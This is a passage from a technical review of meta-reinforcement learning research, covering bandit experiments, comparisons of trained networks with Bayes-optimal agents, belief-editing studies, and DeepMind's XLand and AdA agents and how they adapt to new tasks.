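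The agent switched to the first action in such cases, and its choices as a whole had the pattern that neuroscientists usually interpret as model-based, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Wang and colleagues point out that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspect that their network works like this. It would need only to remember which state currently yields reward and to have two habits, one for each possibility. Because the transitions never changed, training did not require the network to predict them while acting.

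The agent stops taking an action when the action stops being useful, as a planner would. In a planner, the action loses its value because its expected consequences have changed, whereas the simpler network only switches from one stored habit to another. Switching between stored habits works only in the situations that training covered.

### Images with no fixed role

Wang and colleagues adapted a test from a 1949 study by Harlow, in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. The agent saw two photographs on a simulated screen and turned to face one of them. Turning to one photograph, picked arbitrarily for the episode, earned 1 point each time, and turning to the other lost 1 point. The pair stayed the same for up to ten trials, but the photographs' positions varied at random. After training, the researchers tested the agent with photographs it had never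 seen.

The agent's first choice could only be a guess. From the second trial on, it always chose the rewarded photograph, whether or not the first guess was right. Because the roles were arbitrary, the agent would pursue a photograph in an episode where choosing it earned a point and avoid the same photograph in one where choosing it lost a point. The agent also cannot have learned a preference for these particular images in training. Success depended on the network and on luck. With the better of two architectures, 43 per cent of training runs reached this level, compared with 26 per cent for the other.

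### What made the test easy

These results rule out the hypothesis that a network with frozen weights must pursue the same things everywhere. They are much weaker evidence about objects that nearly always gave reward during training. Across training, no ordinary arm in these bandits was better on average than the others, and no photograph was good more often than bad. A fixed preference would have lost the agent reward in a large share of its training episodes, so training had ample opportunity to remove it. None of the bandits resembled the case of the lever that gives reward in 99 per cent of tasks, where a fixed preference loses the agent almost no reward.

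A few things did have the same role in every episode. The maze target was always worth reaching, and the eleventh arm always identified the best arm. In the photograph task, the agent first had to look at a cross in the middle of the screen, which always earned 0.2 points. These are the natural candidates for a value that carries over between episodes, which could be tested by removing the reward for looking at the cross or making the eleventh arm indicate the wrong arm.

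Testing agents trained on linked arms with independent arms is the closest these experiments come to changing the family of tasks. The agents were at a disadvantage there, and although they kept adapting, they used rules that no longer applied. An agent that can switch between tasks within a family therefore may not switch sensibly between tasks outside it.

### The same tasks in 2025 and 2026

The basic bandit result has held up. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, reran RL² on two-armed bandits, including some whose arms changed between good and bad during play. Over at least five training runs per task, its return was close to Bayes-optimal. They also tested it on a game with two doors, one hiding a treasure worth 10 points and the other a tiger that loses the agent 100. The agent can give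 up a point to listen for the tiger. RL² was close to optimal except in the hardest version, where the tiger moved and listening was unreliable. It also learned to pull the informative arm in a variant of the eleven-arm bandit without the structured reward input that Wang and colleagues had provided, but it used the information inconsistently.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) used better controls in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters to play three-armed bandits and scored it on a scale where random play is 0 and perfect knowledge of the arms is 1. When each bandit lasted 30 pulls on average, the model scored 0.704 and Thompson sampling scored 0.614. When the bandit changed after every pull, the model's score fell to 0.043, indistinguishable from random play. Cutting its memory to 32 tokens had the same effect. On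 small grids with holes to avoid, the model scored 0.670 when each map lasted about 30 trials and slightly below zero when every trial had a new map. The advantage therefore came from retaining information about the current task, as expected if the agent infers what to pursue.

Rentschler and Roberts also found a reason for caution about apparent information-seeking. Training that gives no weight to reward from later trials should remove any incentive to explore for their sake. With this training, the score on the grids dropped to 0.408, but on the bandits the model kept exploring with hardly any loss. They attribute the continued exploration to an effect like Thompson sampling, in which uncertainty about the best arm makes the choices vary. An agent that tries an unpromising arm may therefore be unsure which arm is best, without having calculated that the information is worth the reward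 it gives up. Exploration in the eleven-arm bandit is harder to explain this way, because its informative arm is never the best one to pull for its own reward.

RL² is no longer the strongest method on this kind of task. Hoppmann and Scholz report that variBAD earned about twice as much reward as RL² early in training on a gridworld, and that an RL² variant built on a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, overtook the original on simulated robots. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer that, after seeing only a roundabout path to a reward, chose the shortest route, often through states it had not visited. Training on random tables has also grown in scale. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, which trains on a vast set of generated worlds with randomised transitions and rewards. Researchers now also use mazes to test transfer between quite different games.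 *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes training a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and evaluating it on others, including a maze.

Researchers still use bandits, mainly to diagnose how language models explore. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the reward a small model lost on bandits with 5, 10 and 20 arms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the remaining mistakes more closely in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained models on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls and tested them on runs of 300 pulls. The task required less memory than the 2016 versions because the prompt listed each arm's pull count and average reward so far. The trained models performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, including on types of reward they hadn't trained on.

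Their characteristic error was to drop a good arm too soon. Chen and colleagues counted the runs in which a model never chose the best arm again after the 150th pull. The untrained model had no such runs. A model rewarded for copying UCB's choices had them in 9.4 per cent of cases, against 4.7 per cent for UCB itself, even though it chose the best arm more often on average. Its written reasoning suggests that this happened because it used a formula in which an arm's bonus depends only on the number of times that arm has been pulled. UCB's bonus for an arm keeps growing while the arm goes unpulled, so UCB eventually tries it again, but the model could abandon the best arm permanently after a run of bad luck. The rates come from only 64 runs, so the difference is six runs against three. A model trained on the bandit's own rewards did no worse than UCB.

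## What the trained networks represent inside

An agent that scores near the optimum on a family of bandits must be making choices that suit each bandit, but you can't tell from the score how its network arrives at them. In a two-armed bandit with 20 pulls, for example, each pull has four possible results (left or right arm, reward or no reward), so there are about a trillion possible histories. To choose well, the agent needs only the number of pulls and the number of rewards for each arm, and after 20 pulls these four counts can form only 1,771 combinations. A network might keep the counts, which determine the Bayesian belief about the arms. It could also earn almost the same reward by keeping something close to the full sequence, with a suitable response for each kind of sequence that was common in training.

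The two networks could behave differently after a rare history. A network that acts on the counts treats a new sequence like every other sequence with the same counts, so it stops choosing an arm after enough failures, regardless of their order. A network with stored responses may keep choosing that arm if the sequence was rare in training. Whether value gating holds in situations that training seldom covered could therefore depend on which kind of network training produces.

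### Testing whether two agents run the same computation

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, adapted a test from theoretical computer science. A recurrent network with frozen weights is a state machine, which means that two fixed functions govern everything it does:

$$s_t=g(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=f(x_t,s_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest input (in a bandit, the last action and its reward), $s_t$ is the content of memory, and $y_t$ is the output, such as a probability for each action. A Bayes-optimal agent has the same form, and its state is its belief or the counts that determine that belief.

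Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ maps each state of $N$ to a state of $M$ so that the two machines stay in step and produce the same outputs:

$$\phi(g_N(x,s))=g_M(x,\phi(s)),\qquad f_N(x,s)=f_M(x,\phi(s))$$

Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. A trained network will never satisfy these equations exactly, so the researchers measure how far it is from satisfying them.

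1. They give both agents the same inputs. In the bandits, the trained network plays, and the Bayes-optimal agent receives the same actions and rewards.
2. They record both agents' states at every step.
3. They train a small separate network to serve as $\phi$, mapping the recurrent network's states to the Bayes-optimal states. Its mean squared error on new episodes is the state dissimilarity.
4. They put the mapped states into the Bayes-optimal agent and compare its outputs with the recurrent network's own. The difference is the output dissimilarity.
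5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 in the other direction, from Bayes-optimal states to network states.

The first direction tests whether the network's memory contains the belief, and the reverse direction tests whether it contains anything else. A Bayes-optimal predictor is in the same state after the coin tosses heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, because order doesn't matter. Suppose a network's memory holds a 0 after one of these sequences and a 1 after the other. The reverse map, which predicts the network's memory from the Bayes-optimal state, then receives the same input in both cases, and its best guess, 0.5, is wrong both times.

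### Why decoding alone misleads

A simpler and more common method is only to train a decoder that reads the belief out of the network's activity. But a decoder can succeed even on an untrained network. When Mikulik and colleagues mapped network states to Bayes-optimal ones in the bandit tasks, they often found no significant difference in state dissimilarity between untrained and fully trained networks. They suspect a "reservoir effect", in which the random connections of a large untrained network send nearly every history to a different state, so that the state amounts to a complete record of the history. The belief can be calculated from such a record with Bayes' rule, so a powerful decoder can compute it even when the network has not.

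Between two and four dimensions captured 88 to 97 per cent of the variation in the trained networks' memory, but they had captured 93 to 98 per cent before training, so low-dimensional activity is also poor evidence of learning.

A network can contain information without using it. The information is present if some decoder can recover it from the network's activity, and it is used if changing it would change what the network does. For example, an agent's memory may record that a lever has failed ten times in a row while the agent keeps pulling it.

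### The 2020 result

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 small tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item in a sequence, such as a toss of a biased coin or a number drawn from a bell curve with an unknown centre. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks per task.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and in the examples the match lasted for 30 steps, ten more than in training. The network states also mapped well onto the Bayes-optimal states, with low state and output dissimilarity in nearly every task. The low output dissimilarity is more informative, because an untrained network can also have a low state dissimilarity.

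The reverse mapping, from Bayes-optimal states to network states, was worse. When a network acted from a converted state, its outputs often differed noticeably from the optimum. In three of the four bandits, a trained network acting from a converted state lost about as much reward as an untrained network acting from its own state (0.104 against 0.109 in one of them, on the paper's measure). Mikulik and colleagues think the networks separate histories that a Bayesian would treat as the same, and note that training doesn't reward merging them. The conversion set at most four of the 512 dimensions of a bandit network's memory from the Bayes-optimal state and the rest to their average values, so some of the loss may also come from putting the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

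Mikulik and colleagues also claim that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of training, meaning that once training reaches such a policy, it stays there. In their experiments, networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training, then all converged on Bayes-optimal behaviour. This supports the theory for small tasks, but it is evidence only about behaviour, and the networks could behave alike while their memories were organised differently. The claim is also limited to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it. The RL² agent that fell short of the Gittins strategy with 50 arms was outside those limits.

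### An agent that is told the answer

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, also argue that an RL² agent's memory serves as a belief about the task, but their evidence is behavioural. They compared RL² with an agent called RL¹, whose memory they erased after every trial. From the second trial on, they told RL¹ which task it was in. They reason that if RL² performs the same as RL¹, then what RL² carries in memory between trials must be the task's identity.

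They tried this on two environments with two tasks each. In one, only one of two arms ever gave a reward, and an episode allowed ten pulls. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then always chose correctly, for an average of 9.5 points. In the other, a goal lay at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first trial and walked straight to it in the second. Their learning curves were also similar.

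The comparison shows what information RL² has to carry forward, but not how it stores that information. These tasks are also too easy to test whether the agent holds a belief with degrees of confidence. One pull, or one visit to the end of the corridor, reveals which task the agent is in, so remembering a single bit would be enough.

### What the 2025 comparison found missing

Kuo and colleagues ran state machine simulation on a wider range of tasks and with a better control. They compared RL² with an agent that was identical except for a prediction objective. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a narrow bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units, which feeds the policy. In RL², the policy and both layers learn from reward. In the predictive agent, the recurrent and bottleneck layers learn only by predicting the next observation and reward, and the policy learns separately to act on their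 output. The predictive agent is close to variBAD, except that variBAD predicts the whole episode.

The table gives the state dissimilarity at the bottleneck layer, multiplied by 100. "Belief from network" is the error when mapping the network's state to the Bayes-optimal belief, and "network from belief" is the error in the reverse direction. The scales differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

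| Task | RL²: belief from network | RL²: network from belief | Predictive: belief from network | Predictive: network from belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 5.38 | 1.77 | 0.81 |
| Bandit with changing arms (symmetric version) | 0.19 | 2.38 | 0.21 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, fixed, hints 80% reliable | 0.08 | 8.04 | 0.31 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, moving, hints 80% reliable | 0.04 | 6.27 | 0.10 | 1.78 |
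| Eleven-arm bandit | 6.45 | 51.29 | 0.08 | 2.33 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 2.35 | 30.51 | 0.24 | 13.16 |

In every task except the eleven-arm bandit, RL² earned close to the optimal return in the version shown here. But its bottleneck was much harder to predict from the belief than the predictive agent's was, so it was storing something besides the belief. It usually stored the belief too. In the Tiger games and the bandits with changing arms, the belief was at least as easy to read from RL² as from the predictive agent, though RL²'s representation was not compact.

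The predictive agent represents the belief compactly only in the layer that the policy takes as input. On the two-armed bandit, its recurrent layer was harder to predict from the belief than that of RL² (21.37 against 11.43). A narrow layer isn't enough to produce a compact belief, since RL² had a layer of the same size and didn't form one.

The hidden-goal cart task comes closest to testing what an agent pursues. The agent drives along a track to a goal at one end, and must infer which end from a noisy reward that rises as it approaches the goal. Both agents earned close to the optimal return, so both headed for the correct end. Only the predictive agent's bottleneck came near the Bayesian belief about the goal's location, though the reverse mapping still left a sizeable error.

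### Information bought and then wasted

In the eleven-arm task, which Kuo and colleagues call an oracle bandit, RL² pulled the informative arm (the oracle) but used the resulting information inconsistently. The error in reading the belief was 0.51 at the recurrent layer and 6.45 at the bottleneck, on the table's scale. On average, then, the recurrent layer held a good record of which arm was the target, but much of that information was lost on the way to the policy. The bottleneck error varied widely between training runs, so some runs lost far more than others. An untrained network might have stored the information just as accurately. Storing it is easy, but RL² failed to learn how to use it to choose among ten arms.

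An agent may hoard shields on a safe grid even though it has no fixed value for them and its memory correctly represents the grid as safe, because its policy fails to respond to that information. This possibility makes misplaced pursuit harder to diagnose. An experimenter who decoded the task from the recurrent layer would find that the agent had inferred it correctly, and might conclude too quickly that the agent had a fixed value for shields.

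With the prediction objective, the agent learned the optimal strategy for the oracle bandit, and its bottleneck and the Bayesian belief could each be mapped closely onto the other. When Kuo and colleagues removed the penalty on large changes of belief, the error in reading the belief from the bottleneck rose from 0.08 to 24.4. Training the recurrent layer on the reward signal as well brought no improvement. Prediction therefore accounts for most of the benefit, but only when combined with some constraint that keeps the belief simple.

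Kuo and colleagues also trained the agents on the Tiger game with a moving tiger, using hints that were right 70 per cent of the time, and then tested them with hints that were right 80 per cent of the time. The predictive agent had a return of −15.94 and RL² had −25.56. They attribute the gap to the better representation, but RL² had already fallen short of the optimum on the version it trained on, so part of the gap may have carried over from training. The predictive agent's return is also close to what an agent would get by listening at every step and never opening a door. Each listen subtracts 1 point, episodes last 30 to 40 steps, and the discount factor is 0.95, so such an agent would score between −15.7 and −17.4. The predictive agent may have succeeded mainly by leaving the doors shut. The test changed the reliability of the hints but not the values of the treasure and the tiger.

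In a second test, the agents trained on oracle bandits whose target was always one of arms 1 to 5, then continued training on bandits whose target was one of arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new targets significantly faster. This is slightly more direct evidence about carried-over values, since arms 6 to 10 had never been worth pursuing. But the weights changed during the second phase, so the test measured how fast the agents could be retrained, not what they would do in their first episode with a new target.

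### Shared structure or surplus memory

Mikulik and colleagues (2020) and Kuo and colleagues (2025) both report that a Bayes-optimal agent can simulate the trained network, but that the reverse fails. Mikulik and colleagues emphasise the first result and describe the two as structurally equivalent to a large extent, while Kuo and colleagues emphasise the second and conclude that ordinary meta-RL doesn't learn the minimal belief. Some of the difference in tone comes from method. Mikulik's team analysed the recurrent layer on inputs that the trained network had generated, whereas Kuo's team also looked at the bottleneck and let the Bayes-optimal agent generate the inputs, which they consider a stricter test.

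The 2020 interpretation is the better guide to small tasks drawn from the training distribution. In those tasks, the extra information in an RL² network's memory hardly hurts its performance, and the policy may ignore it, since no one has shown otherwise. The 2025 interpretation matters more for unusual situations. A network that represents two equivalent histories differently can also respond to them differently, and training corrects this only for histories that occur often enough. Still, Kuo and colleagues offer only two tests under changed conditions, and neither shows that the extra information caused the poorer result, because the predictive agent differed from RL² in how it learned as well as in what it stored.

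Neither team tested whether replacing the belief changes what the agent pursues. Mikulik and colleagues wrote Bayes-optimal states into their networks, but each state came from the same history the network had experienced. They never took the belief formed after the left arm succeeded and wrote it into a network for which that arm had failed.

### Editing the belief

In such an experiment, the agent would first learn on the lit grid that shields earn nothing in the current task. Researchers would then overwrite its belief with one recorded in an episode where shields earned a point. If the agent starts collecting shields, the stored belief controls the pursuit. If its behavior doesn't change, the decodable belief may be a by-product.

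Published tests of this kind on meta-RL agents are hard to find, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are similar. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained to imitate agents that visit coloured locations in a set order, on a grid or with a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards or goal labels. On the grid, a simple classifier could still identify the current destination from the model's activity, with growing confidence as the model saw more of the route.

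The researchers then froze the model and trained a matrix $U^{(g)}$ for each destination $g$, which alters the activity $e$ at one layer:

$$e\leftarrow e+U^{(g)}e$$

Kobayashi and colleagues switched these matrices on in the right order and got the model to complete longer courses, in orders it had never met, with a high success rate. This shows that changing the activity of a model with fixed weights can steer it to a chosen colour. It is weaker evidence that the model's own inferred destination steers it in normal operation, because they trained the matrices to produce exactly those movements. They could read the destination from the middle of the network to the end, but control worked best in the middle.

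*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that editing the memory of a recurrent agent that had learned from reward made it form and carry out worse plans in specially built puzzle levels. This result leaves open whether changing the agent's belief about the task would change its goal.

The most precise edits to beliefs have been made in models trained only to predict, without rewards. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers to predict the joint behaviour of two simple simulated agents, and found a separate representation of the belief about each. When they replaced one of these beliefs with the belief that a different history would have produced, the model's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those implied by the new belief. This kind of steering was less effective for some other processes.

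Studies of language models conflict on whether representations decoded from a model control its decisions. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening the representation of an answer that the model had not selected shifted its final decision in the intended direction significantly more often than chance. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), however, a highly decodable representation gave almost no control. Pushing the model's activity towards a target action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a push of equal size in a random direction. The paper cautions that the representation might still matter causally, because the interventions covered only certain layers and directions. These results suggest that researchers will have to check whether a decoded belief guides action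 separately for each agent, and perhaps for each layer.

Even a successful edit would need careful interpretation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that the part of a model's activity that represents a belief also contains its prediction of the next word, so an edit to the belief may work only because it changes the prediction. The paper therefore changes the belief in a direction that leaves the prediction unchanged. An RL² agent poses the same problem, because its memory may contain a planned next move as well as any belief about the task. In the shield game, an experimenter could avoid this problem by making the edit while the shield and the apple lie in the same direction, so that both beliefs lead to the same next step, and then observing which one the agent goes for when the paths divide.

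## Large agents trained on very many tasks: XLand, AdA and later systems

An agent playing a bandit has to learn from reward which arm to pursue. DeepMind's large agents of 2021 and 2023 trained on far more varied tasks, but their designers gave them their goals. The 2021 agent, trained in a simulated world called XLand, receives a description of its goal and acts on it. AdA, the 2023 agent, also receives its goal, but it has to discover how its world works and therefore which objects are useful, for example which two combine to make the one it needs. Its results are strong evidence that an agent can revise an object's instrumental value within minutes, but weak evidence that it could infer a change in its goal.

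### Goals written as conditions

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-dimensional world in which up to three players walk around, carry objects and get in each other's way. The objects come in three colours and four shapes. Each player's goal is a condition built from predicates, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "I am holding a purple sphere". A goal can combine predicates with "and", "not" and "or". The player earns one point for every step at which the condition holds, over 900 steps (two minutes of play).

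At each step the agent receives an image from its own viewpoint, readings about whatever it is carrying, and its goal. It doesn't see the other players' goals. Unlike an RL² network, it doesn't receive its reward either, so it has to judge its success by comparing what it sees with what the goal requires. This is closer to multi-task learning than to meta-RL under Beck and colleagues' distinction, because the agent knows what earns points and has to find out only where things are and what the other players are doing.

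The network handles the goal separately from its memory of the world:

1. A recurrent network summarises everything the agent has seen so far. The goal is not among its inputs.
2. A small classifier predicts from this summary which of the goal's predicates are currently true.
3. An attention module, which picks out the parts of the summary that matter for a given query, takes the goal and these predictions as its query. It produces a version of the summary specific to the goal.
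4. The same module does this for each alternative in the goal, and the network estimates the return from pursuing that alternative alone until the end.
5. If one alternative has a higher estimate than the whole goal, the network acts on that alternative's version of the summary.

The last step relies on a simple inequality. If $V^*(g)$ is the best possible return for goal $g$, and $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ are its alternatives, then

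$$V^*(g)\ge\max_i V^*(g_i)$$

because every point the agent could earn from one alternative also counts towards the whole goal. An estimate that breaks the inequality must be wrong, and an extra term in the training loss corrects it.

If the goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow one, and another player takes the purple sphere, the estimate for holding the purple sphere should fall and the agent should turn to the yellow one. If the goal is instead to get near a black pyramid, neither sphere appears in the query. This design is about as close as a designer can come to building value gating into a network by hand, although the trained weights still determine how well it works.

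The choice of tasks also encouraged gating. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a nine-by-nine world has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts. They also estimate that there are more than $10^{18}$ possible goals with three alternatives of three predicates each, which give more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. Every evaluation world contains exactly one object of each colour and shape, and they generated the training worlds in a similar way. Nearly every world therefore contains a purple sphere, but it is only sometimes worth having, much like the arbitrary photographs in the 2016 experiments.

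### What the description came to mean

A description of a goal affects behaviour only through what training rewards when the description is present. XLand offers an unusually clear example. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each starting by imitating the best agent of the generation before. In the first two, the reward was

$$r'_t=|r_t-r_{t-1}|$$

so the agent earned a point whenever its goal condition became true or stopped being true. An agent that received the goal "be near the purple sphere" did best by approaching the sphere, leaving and coming back. From the third generation on, the same description went with the ordinary reward, and the best policy was to stay by the sphere.

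The first reward was meant to encourage exploration. An agent that can't see its reward risks losing points whenever it disturbs the world, so the ordinary reward discourages it from touching anything. The second generation scored at least one point in 91 per cent of the test tasks, but its scores were low. Its 10th-percentile score, which the agent matches or beats in 90 per cent of tasks, was 23 per cent of a reference set by the best mixture of trained agents. By the fifth generation, this score had risen to 82 per cent of the reference, and the median score was 112 per cent.

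The researchers also wrote 42 tests by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training. In one, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope and the agent has to keep it off the red floor without holding it. The final agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 points on these tests, so it got at least 65 per cent of the best achievable score, though it could still have scored very poorly on some of them. Stooke and colleagues also report that the agent scored at least one point in every evaluation task that humans could solve, but a point requires the goal condition to hold for only one step in 900.

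Some of the agent's methods did not change with the situation. Players can carry a gadget that removes another player from the world for three seconds. The agent used it on players holding an object related to its own goal, whatever they intended to do with the object. This is usually sensible in a competitive game, but it would be a mistake if the other player was carrying the object to the right place. The agent's choice of target therefore changed with its stated goal, but its habit of removing players who held relevant objects carried over from one task to another.

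### AdA: a visible goal and hidden rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* introduced AdA in January 2023 and added production rules to XLand. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the new objects replace the ones named in it. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The designers can hide an entire rule, the identity of one object wherever it appears in the rules, or the relation the objects must satisfy.

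AdA always sees its goal, which consists of one predicate about two objects, with or without "not", encoded as six numbers. AdA also receives the image, any unhidden parts of the rules, its last action, its last reward, and the time and trials remaining. It therefore has the inputs of an RL² agent as well as a description of its goal. Because that description already specifies what earns reward, AdA can use the reward input to confirm that it has reached its goal, but not to discover a different goal. The descriptions are always accurate in training, so training need not determine whether AdA would follow its description or its reward if the two disagreed.

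To make a single-player task, the task generator:

1. draws a goal at random;
2. adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order to produce the objects in the goal;
3. places the first ingredients in the world, along with up to ten distractors;
4. adds dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only distractors;
5. hides a randomly chosen part of the rules.

A yellow sphere can therefore be an ingredient in one task, a distractor in another, and part of a dead end in a third. Dead ends penalise an agent that combines objects indiscriminately, because one wrong combination can make the rest of a trial unwinnable.

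Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or up to 300 steps, and a training episode has one to six trials. AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its internal activity from earlier steps and can access it directly. The main version can in principle use about 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length. A plain recurrent network of matched size failed to adapt in these tasks, but giving it access to stored activity as well removed much of the difference.

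Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so a curriculum selects the tasks. The main agent trained on an archive of up to 1,000 tasks with the highest scores for room to improve. The score is the average size of the error in AdA's own predictions of its return,

$$|r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}-v_t|$$

where $v_t$ is the return it predicts at step $t$. Only the last trial counts, because large errors in earlier trials may simply mean that the agent is exploring.

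Such a curriculum changes the distribution that acts as the agent's prior. Even if task B in the lever example were very rare, a curriculum could replay it until the agent improved, as long as the task was in the pool and the agent mispredicted its reward. If the agent correctly expected to lose and pulled the lever anyway, this score would miss the problem.

### Wrong Pair Disappears

In a hand-written test called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA's goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates a black cube when the right objects are brought together, while another destroys ingredients the agent needs if the wrong ones are. The terrain makes this harder because it limits visibility and has drops that the agent can't climb back up.

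In a simplified version of the task that ignores the terrain, there are only two candidate pairs, each equally likely to be the right one. The agent tries one pair and learns which is right, whether or not it gets the black cube. The objects return at the start of the next trial, so a perfect learner would get the cube in half of its first trials and in every later one. Both pairs are worth the same before the first attempt, but afterwards one is worth collecting and the other is worth avoiding, while the value of the black cube stays the same throughout.

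AdA's behaviour followed the same pattern, although it improved more gradually. In episodes of one or two trials, it tried different combinations and reached either the solution or a dead end. In longer episodes, it collected the right objects more efficiently and combined them correctly. With eight trials, its score in the last trial was close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the hand-written tests. A simple description is that AdA valued the black cube all along and learned how to make one, as an agent on the dark grid learns whether monsters are present. An observer who didn't know its goal might give the more complicated description that AdA had come to value certain ingredients.

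Four other tests isolate the change in instrumental value better because they look identical at the start. They have the same layout, the same goal and the same number of hidden rules, and differ only in what the rules are. In one version, AdA has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to trigger three rules in sequence. In a third, it must first destroy a black sphere, because the sphere and the yellow cube required for the goal both vanish if they come into each other's line of sight. The black sphere is a threat in one task but not in another, and AdA can only learn from experience whether it is a threat in the current task.

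In the colour-matching version, AdA tried different objects until it found the rule. After one trial in which an expert controlled its body, AdA triggered the right rule immediately and got a perfect score. It gained less from demonstrations in the harder versions. After watching the three-rule solution, it tended to remember only some of the steps and did not appear to remember that it had to destroy the black sphere.

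### How quickly AdA adapts

The main evaluation in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* used 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator as the training tasks. AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80 per cent of them. Because the tasks are in distribution, they test whether AdA can apply a familiar kind of inference to new rules.

The study also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written single-player tests. The players first practised on 23 tasks, and each attempted any given test with only one number of trials because, unlike AdA, they would remember it from an earlier episode. Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the players, and on most tests AdA improved at least as steeply. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because players reported lag. AdA adapted to new tasks about as fast as people did, but only after training for 100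 billion steps, which is at least a century of continuous play.

The paper describes AdA's exploration as hypothesis-driven, but one result suggests a limit to this. AdA receives the number of trials remaining, and in some tasks an ideal agent with eight trials would give up reward in the first to gain information for the other seven. AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. The paper notes that this may be the best policy in XLand, or that discounting later rewards during training may have discouraged longer-term planning. Either way, AdA learned a great deal from what it tried, but there is no sign that it gave up reward for information, as the bandit agent did when it pulled the eleventh arm.

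AdA kept improving in episodes of up to 13 trials, about twice the longest in training, but showed no further improvement after that. Agents trained on episodes of up to 24 trials kept improving for longer, in episodes of more than 30 minutes. This fits the warning from Ortega and colleagues that longer episodes can put a network's memory into states that did not occur in training.

### Told yellow, heading for black

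Two of the hand-written tests use the same world with different goals. A yellow cube lies to the right and a black cube to the left, and AdA has to remember which way to turn once the goal cube is out of sight. With few trials, AdA scored lower when the goal was the yellow cube. In the example shown, it went to the black cube, which was a dead end.

This is the closest AdA result to a value that ignores its context, but the researchers leave two explanations open. AdA may have acquired a preference for black cubes or a tendency to go left. The generator drew goals uniformly, so black cubes should not have been better targets than yellow ones on average, though the curriculum could have changed the balance. Swapping the two cubes would distinguish the explanations, because an agent that prefers black cubes would then go right, while one that tends to go left would go to the yellow cube.

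After one demonstration by a person or a fine-tuned agent, AdA went to the yellow cube in the next trial. So evidence in memory could override the bias, whatever its source. But the demonstration also showed the route, so AdA may have copied the path without giving its stated goal any more weight.

### A use that training hardly contained

In the Spacer Tool test, AdA has to bring two objects close together, but if it lifts either one or touches it with its body, that object is destroyed. The solution is to push them with a third object. Human players could do this, but AdA couldn't. The researchers point out that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand.

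AdA was trained on an enormous number of tasks in which an object's usefulness depended on hidden rules, and in nearly all of them objects were useful because they could combine or transform. A pusher is useful in a different way, which AdA never discovered. Watching a person solve the task didn't help, and the copy fine-tuned on the hand-written tests also failed. AdA might have controlled the pushing movement poorly, or it might not have treated the third object as a possible tool. In either case, the roles that objects had played in training limited AdA's ability to discover what objects are for, so an agent with gated instrumental values may still overlook an object it needs.

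### More tasks and larger networks

The AdA researchers varied the number of training tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games (each a goal plus its production rules), for 200 million tasks, and the larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, for 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially the ones they found hardest. The gain was bigger for a transformer with 75 million parameters than for one with 23 million. The researchers suggest that this is because large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

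The agents can't have exhausted even the smaller pool. Each training run lasted 25 billion steps, a trial takes at least 75 steps, and the curriculum ran each accepted task for 30 episodes. That allows at most about 11 million tasks, or 6 per cent of the smaller pool. The benefit must therefore come from the greater variety of worlds and games rather than a larger supply of combinations. With 50,000 games, an agent could meet the same game hundreds of times and might memorise what its objects do. With 500,000, memorising is harder and working out the rules is more useful. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only scores. It also increased the numbers of worlds and games together, so its results don't show which mattered.

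Task complexity also affected how performance changed with network size, separately from the number of tasks. When every task took place in one empty room, networks with more than 42 million transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones, even though varying the objects' starting positions kept the number of tasks equal. In varied terrain, performance kept rising with size up to at least 75 million parameters. The two sets of agents had learned from different teachers, which may account for part of the difference.

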